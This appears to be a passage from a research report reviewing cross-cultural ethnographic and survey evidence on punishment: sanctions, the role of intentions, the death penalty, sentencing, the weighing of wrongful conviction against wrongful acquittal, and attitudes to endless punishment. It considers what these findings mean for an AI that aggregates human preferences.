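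Kin groups can help decide the punishment as well as retaliate. Among the Saramaka of Suriname, a man whose wife has committed adultery may turn to her lineage, which can authorise him and his relatives to beat the other man or help them extract a payment, though some lineages prefer to do nothing. Among the Tlingit of Alaska, clans dealt with killings between themselves, and the penalty could be the execution of a member of the killer's clan, not necessarily the killer.

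Garfield and colleagues predicted that victims would punish more where kinship is intensive, but they found no such link. Yet a review by Molho and colleagues describes Enke's analysis of survey data, in which stronger kinship went with greater reliance on punishment by victims (second-party punishment) relative to punishment by third parties. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a coder would count a man who avenges his brother as a third party, while the man may feel that he is a victim himself.

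### Fines, ridicule and execution

In an earlier study, *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (2023), Garfield, Ringen and colleagues read one ethnography for each of 131 largely nonindustrial societies, looking for punishments for adultery, rape, cowardice in war and breaches of religious or food rules. Physical punishment appeared in 38% of the ethnographies, material punishment such as fines in 35%, execution in 34% and damage to reputation in 25%.

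Societies can punish the same offence very differently. An early ethnographer reported that the East African kingdom of Ganda punished incest with death. When Clifford Geertz asked Javanese rice farmers about incest, the only punishment they could name was that the offenders "would be made to eat grass like animals".

Penalties also varied with how people made a living. Punishment through reputation was more common in egalitarian societies and in those that did not store food, although the researchers had expected loss of reputation to matter more in hierarchies. Material penalties were more common where people stored food, and execution was moderately associated with social ranks. One explanation is that hunters who share food every day depend heavily on other people's goodwill, while people who store food have goods that can be taken as a fine.

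Customary penalties are limited evidence of people's preferences. A community without stored wealth or prisons cannot impose a large fine or a ten-year sentence, so its customs don't show whether its members would want either. Customs may also change quickly. Punishments were only slightly more similar among societies with a shared ancestry than among unrelated ones, whereas earlier research found that marriage norms persist much longer. However, a single book is a noisy record of a society, and the noise would hide some of the resemblance between related societies.

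### Why frequency in texts is not frequency in life

In the study of 60 societies, coders found third-party punishment in about 37% of the paragraphs and punishment by victims in about 3%. These percentages don't measure how often each kind of punishment happens, because the search looked for subjects such as the execution of justice. Ethnographers are also more likely to see and write about a trial than about a woman who quietly stops lending tools to the neighbour who cheated her.

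A text's failure to mention a punishment also does not show that people never used it. Across the 131 societies, Garfield and colleagues found only one explicit statement that people did not use a particular penalty for a particular offence. Longer documents contained more evidence of all four kinds of punishment, as one would expect if shorter ones leave things out.

Studies of actual disputes can produce different findings. Singh and Garfield verified 444 transgressions among the Mentawai of Indonesia and found no evidence that third parties punished the offenders. Victims were more likely to demand a penalty, and outsiders often mediated. Wiessner studied 333 customary court cases among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, where third parties played important roles, mainly in restoring relationships.

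Ethnographies probably miss gossip more than any other punishment, because people gossip out of the offender's hearing and often out of the ethnographer's. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020), 257 Dutch adults kept diaries for two weeks and reported 1,507 violations. In their daily reports, they had gossiped about the offender in 44.1% of cases, confronted him in 35.4% and avoided him in 34.8%. Gossip was the most common response, even though damage to reputation was the rarest of the four penalties in the ethnographies. Dutch city life may explain some of the difference, but diarists can also report gossip that a visiting anthropologist might not hear.

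The diaries also recorded what people felt like doing, which often differed from what they did. Victims and onlookers had similar urges to punish, but the odds of confronting the offender were almost three times as high for victims. People with less power than the offender confronted less and gossiped more. People felt a stronger urge to punish violations that seemed worse, but they were slightly less likely to confront the offender. Fear of retaliation would explain this. An AI that inferred preferences only from behavior might therefore conclude that people want less confrontation with the worst offenders, when they actually want more but are afraid to act.

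### No single scale of punitiveness

*Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) tested whether societies that approve more of one sanction also approve more of the others, as they would if some societies were simply more punitive. The study surveyed 22,863 people in 57 countries, about four-fifths of them students. Participants considered ten scenarios. In one, somebody depleted a shared resource, and in others people behaved out of place, for example by listening to music on headphones at a funeral. Participants rated the behaviour and four responses to it on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate). The responses were an angry remark, gossip, avoiding the person in future (ostracism) and doing nothing. Ratings of physical confrontation came from two scenarios in which someone physically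 attacked an offender.

People almost everywhere considered sanctions more appropriate when the behaviour was worse, but they disagreed about which sanction to use. The top-rated response was an angry remark in 26 countries and doing nothing in the other 31. In 17 of those 31, gossip was the highest-rated sanction. A questionnaire that asked only how to punish the offender would have left out the top-rated response in more than half of the countries.

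The table shows how a country's approval of one sanction was related to its approval of another, after controlling for approval of doing nothing. A positive number means countries that approved more of one tended to approve more of the other.

| | Physical confrontation | Angry remark | Ostracism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry remark | 0.14 | | |
| Ostracism | 0.56 | −0.27 | |
| Gossip | −0.72 | −0.50 | −0.57 |

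Countries that approved less of physical confrontation and ostracism approved more of gossip. Approval of angry remarks did little to predict approval of hitting someone. Richer and more gender-equal countries tended to favour gossip and reject physical confrontation. Ranking countries by approval of gossip would therefore roughly reverse a ranking by approval of physical confrontation, and neither is clearly a better measure of punitiveness.

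Part of this pattern could be an artefact of how the ratings were adjusted. Some people give high ratings to everything, so Eriksson and colleagues shifted each participant's 50 ratings to give everyone the same average. A higher adjusted rating for gossip must then be offset by lower ones elsewhere, which pushes correlations downwards. The adjustment also shrinks general differences in punitiveness. Thirty-five of the 50 ratings concern sanctions, so if people in one country rated all of those a point higher, only 0.3 of a point would remain. As a check, the researchers measured approval of each sanction relative to doing nothing, which would restore the full point. The pattern across countries stayed broadly the same, so the opposition between gossip and the harsher sanctions is probably real.

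These are stated attitudes to minor offences, mostly from students in university cities, and they may not extend to theft or murder. People in countries that approved more of a sanction also reported using it more (correlations of 0.40 to 0.60), so the attitudes have some connection with behaviour, though a weaker one with costly punishment. Molho and colleagues note that people in more individualistic countries approved less of confrontation in this survey, but that a meta-analysis of ultimatum games found no link between individualism and refusing unfair offers.

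### Whether the offender meant to do it

Societies may also disagree about whether there is anything to punish. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) presented short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including the Hadza, the Tsimane and the Himba, who herd livestock in Namibia. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. In each story, a person hit someone, poisoned a village well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo.

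Each participant heard four stories. In one the act was deliberate, and in another it was an accident, such as a man taking a bag he mistakes for his own. The other two didn't state the character's intention, but one gave him a reason to do it and the other gave him a reason not to. Participants then judged on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether the person deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him. The three answers correlated closely enough that the researchers combined them.

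Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgment one point harsher were five times as high when an act was deliberate or motivated. Intention mattered most for theft, where it multiplied the odds by 20, compared with 7 for poisoning and 1.5 for the food taboo. Its effect also varied most between societies for theft. Intention had the largest effects in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa, an island group in Fiji. In another set of stories, a man who had struck someone had an excuse, such as self-defence, insanity or a mistaken belief that he was breaking up a fight. Societies varied in how much such excuses counted.

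The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016), in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, doubted that words like "punishment" and "on purpose" have similar enough meanings across societies for researchers to compare the scores. He pointed out that Yasawans gave much the same mild rating to everything, including poisoning, and suggested they may have thought the proper way to answer was to point to the middle of the scale. In reply, Barrett accepted that differences in interpretation might explain some, much or even all of the variation, but defended collecting comparable data first and explaining it later. Sperber's objection is strong for Yasawa but weaker for the study as a whole, because people in most of the societies did distinguish deliberate acts from accidents.

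Fieldwork in Madagascar suggests that such answers can also be misread as blame. Someone who says that an accident calls for a penalty may be thinking about repair without blaming anyone. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that Malagasy people expect catastrophe to follow incest even if the couple did not know they were related. Innocent people suffer for it, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet Malagasy people understand the difference between knowing and unknowing incest, and they consider blame separately from what incest would mean for society. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* adds that people everywhere judge some matters by acts and outcomes alone, so societies may differ mainly in which matters they treat that way.

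### What an average takes for granted

An AI that averaged answers to "how much punishment?" would assume that people agree on what counts as punishment, who may inflict it and what makes an act culpable. In the case of the mistaken bag, they may disagree about culpability. Suppose half of the respondents would fine anyone $100 for taking another person's bag, even if he believed it was his own. The other half would fine a thief $200 but wouldn't fine someone who made an honest mistake. The average fine is $150 for theft and $50 for the mistake. The $150 fine is a reasonable compromise because all the respondents think the thief deserves a fine, but the $50 fine punishes a man who half of them think has done nothing wrong.

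Different forms of punishment can't be averaged without a common unit. If one Saramaka lineage wants a beating, another a payment and a third no action, someone must first decide how many blows equal how much money. A designer could ask respondents for that exchange rate, but the 57-country survey suggests that their answers would differ too. Separate votes on form, severity and guilt avoid the conversion, but because the questions are linked, the results can combine into a punishment that few people support.

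Severity ratings don't cover who may punish, so that question is easy to overlook. Molho and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which students in all eight countries studied rated punishment by a group as more appropriate, on average, than punishment by an individual. A Tlingit clan, a Kachin court in Myanmar and a Dutch victim confronting a colleague each have some recognised standing to punish. None of these studies examined whether a machine could have that standing. An AI could therefore match the average severity rating exactly and still do something that most respondents would reject.

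*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people condemned wrongs less when they had happened long ago or far away, or when local authorities approved of them. If people also prefer milder punishment for distant wrongs, a worldwide average of preferences would tend to be more lenient than what the offender's neighbours want, because nearly everyone who contributed to it would live far away.

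## Surveys on crime: the death penalty, prison and wrongful conviction

Pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries about the punishments that states impose, including those for murder. The answers are only stated attitudes, but most of the samples are larger and more varied than those in the economic games. Four sets of surveys also asked the same question in many countries.

| Survey | Question | Latest broad round | Coverage |
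|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey and its European counterpart | How justifiable is the death penalty, from 1 (never) to 10 (always)? | 2017–2020 | 81 countries |
| International Crime Victims Survey | What sentence should a 21-year-old man get for a second burglary, this time of a colour television? | 2004–2005 | 32 countries, some represented by one city |
| International Social Survey Programme | Which mistake by a court is worse, convicting someone innocent or freeing someone guilty? | 2016 | 35 countries |
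| Pew Research Center's survey of Muslims | Should the law include penalties such as amputation for theft or death for leaving Islam? | Published in 2013 | 39 countries |

The burglary figures are now more than twenty years old, and for judicial errors the fullest comparison between countries still uses the 2006 round.

### Whether the death penalty is justifiable

*Attitudes towards the death penalty* (McCarthy and Brunton-Smith, 2022) analysed 135,000 people's answers to the first question. The share who support the death penalty depends on the cutoff score. About 28% gave a score of 6 or more, which the paper counts as support, but 58% gave a score above 1, meaning they thought the death penalty could be justified at least slightly. Someone who answers 3 may want it only for mass murderers, or may dislike it without quite ruling it out.

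By the stricter count, about 70% of people in Iran supported the death penalty, and levels were similar in Egypt and Taiwan. Support was under 10% in Georgia, Armenia, Greece and Iceland. It averaged 37% in countries that retain the death penalty and 25% in countries that have abolished it, but it was 40% in the United Kingdom, which has no death penalty, and only about 15% in Nigeria and Bangladesh, which retain it.

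Differences between countries accounted for about 14% of the variation in support for the death penalty, so most of the disagreement is between people in the same country. In the games that Henrich and colleagues ran in 15 populations, the corresponding figure was over a third, though the two measures are not strictly comparable.

Some influences on opinion also reverse depending on whether a country has abolished the death penalty. People who often attended religious services were less likely than non-attenders to support it in countries that had abolished it, and slightly more likely in countries that had kept it. The same was true of people who were satisfied with their government. Perhaps people who trust their institutions adopt the official view. Some respondents may instead have been cautious, because most interviews were face to face and people who fear the state have reason both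 to praise the government and to approve of its penalties. The survey can't separate these explanations.

In both kinds of country, people who thought immigrants were bad for national development were more likely to support the death penalty. The death penalty question doesn't mention immigrants or any crime, so respondents had to imagine the offender themselves. An AI that combined these scores would be combining views about different imagined offenders.

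### How the question changes the answer

Measured support for the death penalty depends a lot on how pollsters ask. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports the newest large American poll, from July 2026, in which 66% of 3,554 adults favoured the death penalty and 32% opposed it. Gallup had found only 52% in favour in October 2025, according to *USA*, a page by Hands Off Cain, which campaigns against executions.

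Most of that gap probably comes from the survey method. Pew interviews nearly all its respondents online, while Gallup has traditionally used the telephone. When Pew ran the two methods side by side in 2019 and 2020, support for the death penalty was 9 to 13 percentage points lower by telephone. People may be more willing to endorse it online than to an interviewer. If so, it isn't obvious which answer is more honest, since people can hide a harsh opinion out of embarrassment or express one carelessly because nobody is listening.

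The two pollsters also report different trends. In Pew's online surveys, support rose from 60% in 2021 to 66% in 2026, about its 2020 level. Gallup's June 2026 poll found that 52% of Americans considered the death penalty morally acceptable, a record low, according to the Death Penalty Information Center (2026). The pollsters' results differ more for young people. Pew found 59% support among adults under 30, while Gallup found 41% among those under 35 in 2025, according to the Death Penalty Information Center.

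The headline figures for the United States and Japan don't show what people would choose if they had an alternative. In October 2019 Gallup asked Americans whether death or life imprisonment without parole was the better penalty for murder, and 60% chose life imprisonment, although a majority in the same period said they favoured the death penalty. These results are consistent, because a person can accept a punishment and still prefer another. Japan's government asks respondents whether the death penalty should be abolished or is unavoidable in some cases. In its 2024 survey 83% chose the second option, which even someone who would execute only a single terrorist could choose.

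Describing specific cases can change people's answers even more. For *The Death Penalty in Malaysia* (2013), the criminologist Roger Hood surveyed 1,535 Malaysians when death was the mandatory sentence for murder. About 91% favoured the death penalty for murder, and 56% said it should be mandatory. Hood then described individual murders, with details about the killer and the circumstances, and asked what the sentence should be. Only 14% of those who had favoured a mandatory death sentence chose death in every case they judged. An AI deciding a real murderer's sentence would face something much closer to Hood's cases than to his opening question, so a designer who used the opening question would get far more executions than the respondents wanted.

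### A second burglary

Respondents to the International Crime Victims Survey chose a punishment for a burglar much like the one an English court sentenced at the start of this report. The options were a fine, prison, community service, a suspended sentence or something else, and those who chose prison said for how long. *Public Attitudes and Sentencing Policies Across the World* (van Kesteren, 2009) reports that 39% of people in the national samples chose community service and 37% chose prison. Support for prison ranged from 12% in Switzerland to more than half in Japan and Mexico, and reached 76% in Johannesburg.

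The table sets those answers beside answers to the question about judicial errors, for 12 countries.

| Country | Prison for the burglar, 2004–05 (%) | Convicting the innocent is worse, 2006 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 55 | 62 |
| Britain (burglary: England and Wales) | 51 | 52 |
| United States | 47 | 68 |
| Canada | 44 | 59 |
| Australia | 33 | 60 |
| Sweden | 33 | 72 |
| Norway | 29 | 84 |
| Germany | 19 | 62 |
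| Spain | 17 | 62 |
| Finland | 15 | 74 |
| France | 13 | 76 |
| Switzerland | 12 | 76 |

At least among rich countries, where fewer people wanted prison, people tended to worry more about convicting the innocent, although the pattern is loose. By contrast, Eriksson and colleagues found no single scale of punitiveness across different sanctions for minor offences.

In countries where more people chose prison, those who chose it also wanted longer terms (a correlation of 0.51). Americans who chose prison in 2004 recommended an average of 28 months, down from 37 months in 1989. Much of the difference between countries was associated with their levels of common crime and income inequality. After Van Kesteren controlled for both, English-speaking countries no longer appeared harsher. An analysis of only about thirty countries can't establish that crime and inequality cause harsher preferences,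 but it suggests that some of what looks like culture is a response to circumstances.

The list of options varied between countries. Polish respondents could also choose a labour camp, and the published figure of 34% for prison in Poland includes the roughly 23% who did. In most developing countries, the researchers sampled only one large city, so the Johannesburg figure may be a poor guide to views in rural South Africa. A colour television has also become a much smaller loss since 1989, though Van Kesteren thinks people react to the burglar's repeat offending rather than to what he stole.

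The same penalty may not be equally severe everywhere. Van Kesteren placed the sentences on one scale of severity, using a statistical method that infers how severe each option is from the kinds of people who choose it. A fine came out as slightly harsher than a prison term of under a year in data from cities in 57 countries, but not in data from 30 developed countries alone. He suggests that people in developing countries regard a heavy fine as worse than a short time in prison. This evidence is indirect, but if he is right, an AI that recorded "fine" as the lenient answer would misread a poor respondent who meant to be severe.

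Van Kesteren found that, after controlling for the amount of serious crime, countries whose people wanted tougher sentences punished slightly less severely, if anything. Attitudes to judicial errors may correspond better to what states do, since *Preferences for criminal justice error types* reports a strong correlation between those attitudes and imprisonment rates.

### Convicting the innocent or freeing the guilty

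The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. His ratio has a consequence for how sure a judge must be. Suppose a wrongful conviction is R times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the probability that the defendant is guilty is p. Convicting risks a harm of R × (1 − p) and acquitting risks a harm of p, so the judge should convict only when

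p > R / (R + 1)

Blackstone's ratio treats convicting one innocent person as ten times as bad as acquitting one guilty person, so a judge who follows it must be at least 91% sure of guilt to convict. If the two errors are equally bad, anything over 50% is enough. The same arithmetic applies to an AI that freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud, so people's attitudes to these errors matter as much to an innocent suspect as their preferred sentences do.

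Xiong, Greenleaf and Goldschmidt (2017), in *Citizen attitudes toward errors in criminal justice*, compared answers from up to 38 countries and regions between 1985 and 2006 on whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to free a guilty one. In the 2006 round, 62% of respondents thought convicting the innocent was worse, 25% thought freeing the guilty was worse, and 13% could not choose or did not answer. Norwegians were the most concerned about convicting the innocent. In Taiwan (47% to 38%), South Africa (45% to 39%) and Cyprus (46% to 40%), more people thought it worse to free the guilty than to convict the innocent. In a separate Chinese survey in 2005, 44% were more concerned about convicting the innocent and 42% about freeing the guilty.

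Survey evidence is mixed on Xiong and colleagues' claim that support for Blackstone's principle has been declining around the world. The average share of people who thought convicting an innocent person was worse than letting a guilty one go free fell from 71% in 1985 to 62% in 2006, but the first figure covers six countries and the second covers 38, including the three where more people held the opposite view. The share did fall by 12 to 15 percentage points in Britain, Australia and West Germany. Among the 22 populations surveyed in both 1996 and 2006, it fell in 12 and rose in 10, including a 22-point rise in Poland.

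Later figures weaken the claim further. The General Social Survey's *verdict* page shows that 78% of Americans who chose an answer in 2016 thought convicting an innocent person was worse than letting a guilty one go free, the highest share since the question began in 1985. *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go Free* (Uhl, 2023) reports 65% for Germany in 2016. In western Germany, the share rose from 62% in 2006 to 67% in 2016.

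None of these respondents could answer that the two errors are equally bad. When Americans had that option, 63% chose it, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, which draws on surveys of more than 12,000 people. Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, conclude that most people are unwilling to err towards freeing the guilty. Taken literally, the majority view would let a court convict anyone who was more likely guilty than not. Probably few respondents meant this, and some may have called the errors "equally harmful" only to say that both are terrible. Still, mock jurors who rated the errors as equal were more likely to convict, and reminding jurors of Blackstone's principle has not so far changed that.

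People also answer differently when they picture the consequences. Uhl describes a study in which Scurich first asked Americans whether it was worse in general to convict the innocent or free the guilty, and 85% said convicting the innocent. He then asked whether they would rather spend a day in prison after a wrongful conviction or be assaulted by someone a court had wrongly freed. 75% were more averse to the wrongful conviction, and about a quarter of the participants had changed their answer. Other pairs of harms might have given a different result.

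The ratio people accept also depends on the crime. In a study of students by Sommer and colleagues, the typical respondent would free fewer than ten guilty people to save one innocent person from a conviction for murder, but more than 40 for embezzlement. By the formula above, they would demand less certainty before convicting someone of murder, even though a mistake there does the defendant the most damage. Presumably they were thinking about what a freed murderer might do next. A single worldwide ratio would hide that reasoning, and would be too strict or too lax for most of the crimes an AI applied it to.

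### Amputation, stoning and religious law

The Pew Research Center's 2013 survey, *The World's Muslims*, is the main cross-national source on corporal punishment. Most respondents favoured religious law for family and property disputes, while fewer supported whipping or cutting off hands, according to its overview. The Washington Times (2026) was still using the survey in March 2026 to describe Muslim opinion.

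Pew's figures on harsh penalties cover only people who wanted sharia, or Islamic law, to be the law of the land. In the passages TheBlaze (2013) quotes, 88% of this group in Pakistan and 81% in Afghanistan supported penalties such as whipping or amputation for theft, compared with about half in Bangladesh. At least half supported them in 10 of the 20 countries with enough respondents to analyse.

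Such figures are easy to misreport. In Pakistan, 84% of Muslims wanted sharia as official law, and 88% of that group supported corporal punishment, which amounts to about 74% of all Pakistani Muslims. Even that is a minimum, because it assumes that everyone outside the group was opposed. WWRN's headline *64 percent of Muslims in Egypt and Pakistan support the death penalty* appears to rest on the same assumption, applied to the death penalty for leaving Islam. The Pew Research Center's *Stoning Adulterers* describes an earlier Pew survey that gave figures for all Muslims, in which 84% in Egypt and 76% in Pakistan favoured death for leaving the religion, and 82% in each country favoured stoning adulterers.

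These answers are hard to reconcile with the World Values Survey. McCarthy and Brunton-Smith name Pakistan as a country that uses the death penalty often but whose people are relatively critical of it. In Nigeria, where roughly half the population is Muslim, 56% of Muslims endorsed stoning for adultery, yet only about 15% of Nigerians counted as supporters of the death penalty in the World Values Survey. Opinions may have shifted between the surveys, but the questions also differ. The first is about a religious rule, which a believer may feel unable to reject in front of an interviewer. The second comes at the end of a long list of acts that includes tax evasion, wife-beating and political violence, and respondents who have just condemned most of these may condemn the death penalty too. Translators also had to find words for "justifiable" in dozens of languages. An AI trained on Nigerians'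 answers to the first question would favour stoning more than one trained on their answers to the second.

Respondents also disagreed about who should be subject to these laws. The Los Angeles Times' *Survey* reports that more than two-thirds of Pakistan's sharia supporters would apply sharia only to Muslims, while nearly three-quarters of Egypt's would apply it to all citizens. The first group's preference is still about other people, because it would punish Muslims who want to leave the religion.

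### Whether people follow desert or deterrence

Most of these surveys measured how severe a punishment people want but not why they want it. The American poll is a partial exception. Oliphant and Cerda found that 90% of those who favour the death penalty think it morally justified for a crime like murder, but only 50% think it deters serious crime. So roughly a third of American adults support executions without claiming that they deter serious crime. Some of these supporters may want to prevent murderers from killing again, so they are not necessarily all retributivists.

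Psychologists have tested motives more directly with cases in which desert and deterrence lead to different sentences. If the police catch only one in ten offenders, a penalty has to be about ten times as large to pose the same average threat as one that every offender suffers. A sentence aimed at deterrence should therefore be harsher when a crime is hard to detect, while a deserved sentence should stay the same because the wrong is the same.

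In *Why Do We Punish?* (2002), Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson gave American participants short descriptions of crimes, varying details relevant to what the offender deserved and details relevant to deterrence. Participants recommended harsher sentences when the offence was more serious or the offender had less excuse. The likelihood of detection and the frequency of the crime made little difference. In a later study in the same article, participants said they strongly supported deterrence but still sentenced individual offenders according to what they deserved.

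The experiment is good evidence that people don't set sentences the way a deterrence theorist would, but weaker evidence that they don't care about preventing crime. Few people have worked out how penalties should vary with the chance of being caught, so someone could hope that a prison term will deter others without adjusting it for that chance.

*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (2014), by Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, avoids this difficulty. Players in an economic game could pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had treated another player unfairly. In one condition the target learned of the punishment. In the other he never found out, so it could not teach him anything. Many players still paid for the hidden punishment, including onlookers he had not harmed. Players' stated views on retribution did not predict how much retributive punishment they paid for, although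 their stated views on deterrence did match their behaviour. A designer who tried to filter out retributive preferences by asking people about their motives would therefore miss many of them. However, the sums were small, and some players may have wanted only to leave the wrongdoer with less money, not to make him suffer.

Both experiments took place in Western countries, and researchers have run far fewer tests of this kind in Africa, Asia or Latin America. The international surveys don't show why people chose a particular sentence. We don't know whether the 76% in Johannesburg who chose prison wanted the burglar to suffer or wanted him off the street, though the second motive is plausible in a city with so much burglary.

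A wish for harsh justice may also differ from a wish for personal revenge. Uhl found that Germans who thought it important to make anyone who harmed them suffer were no more likely than other Germans to think that freeing the guilty is the worse error. People who believed that everyone should obey the law without exception were more likely to think so.

### Agreement about which crimes are worse

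People who disagree about how severely to punish crimes often agree about which crimes are more serious. In *Comparative Deviance* (1976), the criminologist Graeme Newman surveyed people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia. Respondents broadly agreed on the relative seriousness of traditional crimes such as robbery, but disagreed about acts such as abortion and homosexuality, and about how severely to punish. In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), Robinson and Kurzban asked Americans to rank 24 short descriptions of crimes by how much punishment each deserved. Their agreement was 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

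*The Origins of Criminal Law* (Sznycer and Patrick, 2020) looked for the same agreement across thousands of years. Participants in the United States and India read offences from the Laws of Eshnunna, a Mesopotamian code nearly 4,000 years old, and from the Tang Code of seventh-century China, without the original penalties. The offences they thought most wrong, and would punish most, were generally the ones that the ancient lawmakers had punished most heavily. Sznycer and Patrick argue that criminal law grew out of intuitions that all humans share. They acknowledge other explanations, including that any society with property and violence will learn which acts do the most damage.

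People can match the order of the Tang penalties without endorsing the penalties themselves, which included beating with a stick and strangulation. However, Sommer and colleagues found that Estonian and American students ranked the seriousness of offences differently. The legal scholars Braman, Kahan and Hoffman object in *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism* (2010) that researchers get consensus by describing cases whose wrongness nobody disputes. People may all agree that an unprovoked killing is worse than a theft but still disagree about whether a particular killing was self-defence.

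Even if people agreed completely on how crimes rank in seriousness, an AI could not work out sentences from that ranking alone. Suppose one person would give a thief a fine, a robber one year in prison and a murderer ten, while another would give them one year, ten years and death. Both rank the crimes the same way, but the designer still has to decide how severe the harshest penalty may be and how steeply the others fall below it. From the ranking, the AI could infer that the burglar should be treated more leniently than a robber, but not whether he should go to prison. In Johannesburg, 76% of people would have sent him there, compared with 12% in Switzerland.

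## A survey on endless punishment in six countries

The surveys on crime covered penalties that states can impose. None asked about endless punishment, which no state could carry out but a very powerful AI perhaps could. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus, Harris and colleagues, 2026), an essay about what fanatics might do with advanced technology, reports a survey that asked 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia about such punishment. Its results are based on the 1,084 people who passed a series of quality checks. In every country, a minority wanted some people to suffer extreme pain forever. The size of that minority depends heavily on how one treats careless and inconsistent answers, especially outside the US and the UK.

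### Three statements and a strict measure

Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that, if hell doesn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The second was that the participant would, if able, create a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. The third was that the world should have such a system.

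The second and third statements are easy to agree with by accident, because someone who thinks nobody deserves endless pain could still agree that "deserving people" should get it. So the researchers also asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, with 11 options from "Not at all" to "Forever". Participants then used a slider to indicate what share of all people deserve unbearable pain forever. To meet the strict measure, a participant had to agree with a statement (5 or above), choose "Forever" and set the share at 1% or more.

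| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of endless pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of all participants thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the share at 7% or more. The influence of people with these views on an AI that aggregates human values would depend on the aggregation rule and, under some rules, on what they could obtain by bargaining.

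The 1% threshold is demanding, because 1% of humanity is more than 80 million people. Someone who sincerely wanted endless pain for a few thousand mass murderers would not meet it. In Pakistan, 51% agreed with creating hell and 25% also chose "Forever", but only 10.5% also put the share at 1% or more. Althaus and colleagues treat this drop mainly as a sign of inconsistency. But some of the people who met the first two conditions and not the third may have had only a small number of wrongdoers in mind.

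### How careful the answers were

To be included, participants had to pass two attention checks, say they had answered honestly and give a plausible age. Earlier in the survey they had also said what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life, and the researchers dropped anyone whose two shares came to more than 110%, allowing the extra ten points for bad arithmetic. Together the checks removed about two-thirds of participants overall and 87% of those in Pakistan. The researchers also tried a stricter sample of 748 people who were fluent in the survey's language, wrote thoughtful free-text answers and gave shares totalling no more than 100%. Their answers were similar, though somewhat less retributive.

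Dropping so many careless respondents may have made the sample less representative, and may have left few people in it. If the six national samples were about equal in size, fewer than 70 Pakistanis were left, and the margin of error on Pakistan's 10.5% would be about seven percentage points.

Critics and researchers debated the survey's data quality in the comments under an essay on China, *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025). Wei Dai had argued that belief in eternal punishment is more prominent in the West, and Althaus cited the survey in reply. Wei Dai then found a table in the supplementary material that seemed to show that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58% of all people deserve endless pain. He called this so crazy that there had to be another explanation, such as mixed-up results or random answers. Althaus explained that the table included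 almost all respondents, even those who had failed the checks. In the filtered sample, a quarter of Chinese respondents put the share at 10% or more. Wei Dai replied that if Chinese participants had been so much less careful before filtering, those who passed probably still gave noisier answers than the Americans and the British.

Harris, who analysed the data, answered that someone choosing at random would be very unlikely to meet the strict measure. Such a person would agree with a statement three times in seven and choose "Forever" one time in 11, giving them a chance of about 4%. She added that the share of participants meeting the measure stayed about the same when she included everyone the checks had removed. Wei Dai had also passed on a suggestion to use response times to identify careless participants, but the researchers had not recorded times for individual questions. Harris did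 not want to model carelessness in other ways because of the assumptions this would require.

Her second point is less reassuring than it sounds. If the excluded two-thirds had answered at random, putting them back would have cut a figure of 20% to about 10%. The figure barely moved, so they must not have answered at random. They may have held much the same views as everyone else. But some careless people agree with whatever they read, or always click the last option, and anyone who did both would meet the strict measure every time. The 110% rule excludes the most extreme of them, who would also say that everybody deserves a happy life, but putting everyone back includes them again.

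A rough calculation shows how consistent people's answers were. In the US and the UK, 18–20% agreed with creating hell and 18–19% chose "Forever". If these answers were unrelated, and about half of people put the share at 1% or more, as in the whole sample, only about 2% would have met the strict measure. In fact 11–14% did, at least five times as many. In the other four countries, 51–57% agreed with creating hell and 32–43% chose "Forever", so unrelated answers would produce 8–12%. The 19–25% who met the measure in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey is about twice that, while Pakistan's 10.5% is no higher than unrelated answers would give. The evidence that some people consistently endorse endless punishment is therefore strongest in the US and the UK, even though fewer people there agreed with creating hell or chose "Forever".

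It also isn't clear that cultural differences explain the gap between countries. The American and British answers in that calculation came from one online panel, Prolific, and the answers from the other four countries came from another, Positly. The two panels differ a great deal even within the United States, where about 39% of the Prolific sample were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% of a separate Positly sample. The Positly figure is much closer to what representative surveys find. Comparing the two American samples' answers to the question about hell would help show how much of the international gap comes from the panels.

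Professional translators prepared the questionnaires, but Sperber's doubt about whether words like "punishment" mean the same thing everywhere applies at least as much to "evil" and "unbearable". A country's position can also depend heavily on the choice of measure. Pakistan is close to Turkey and Saudi Arabia on simple agreement with creating hell, but close to Britain on the strict measure.

### Believing in hell and wanting to create it

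The order of the countries does not follow religion. In China, where most people are atheist or agnostic, about 16–19% of respondents met the strict measure, compared with about 10–14% in the mostly Christian United States, according to Althaus's forum comment. Pakistan and Saudi Arabia both have Muslim majorities but ended up in different groups. Buddhism is also an unlikely source of the Chinese "Forever" answers, because in Buddhism people stay in hell only until they have exhausted their bad karma.

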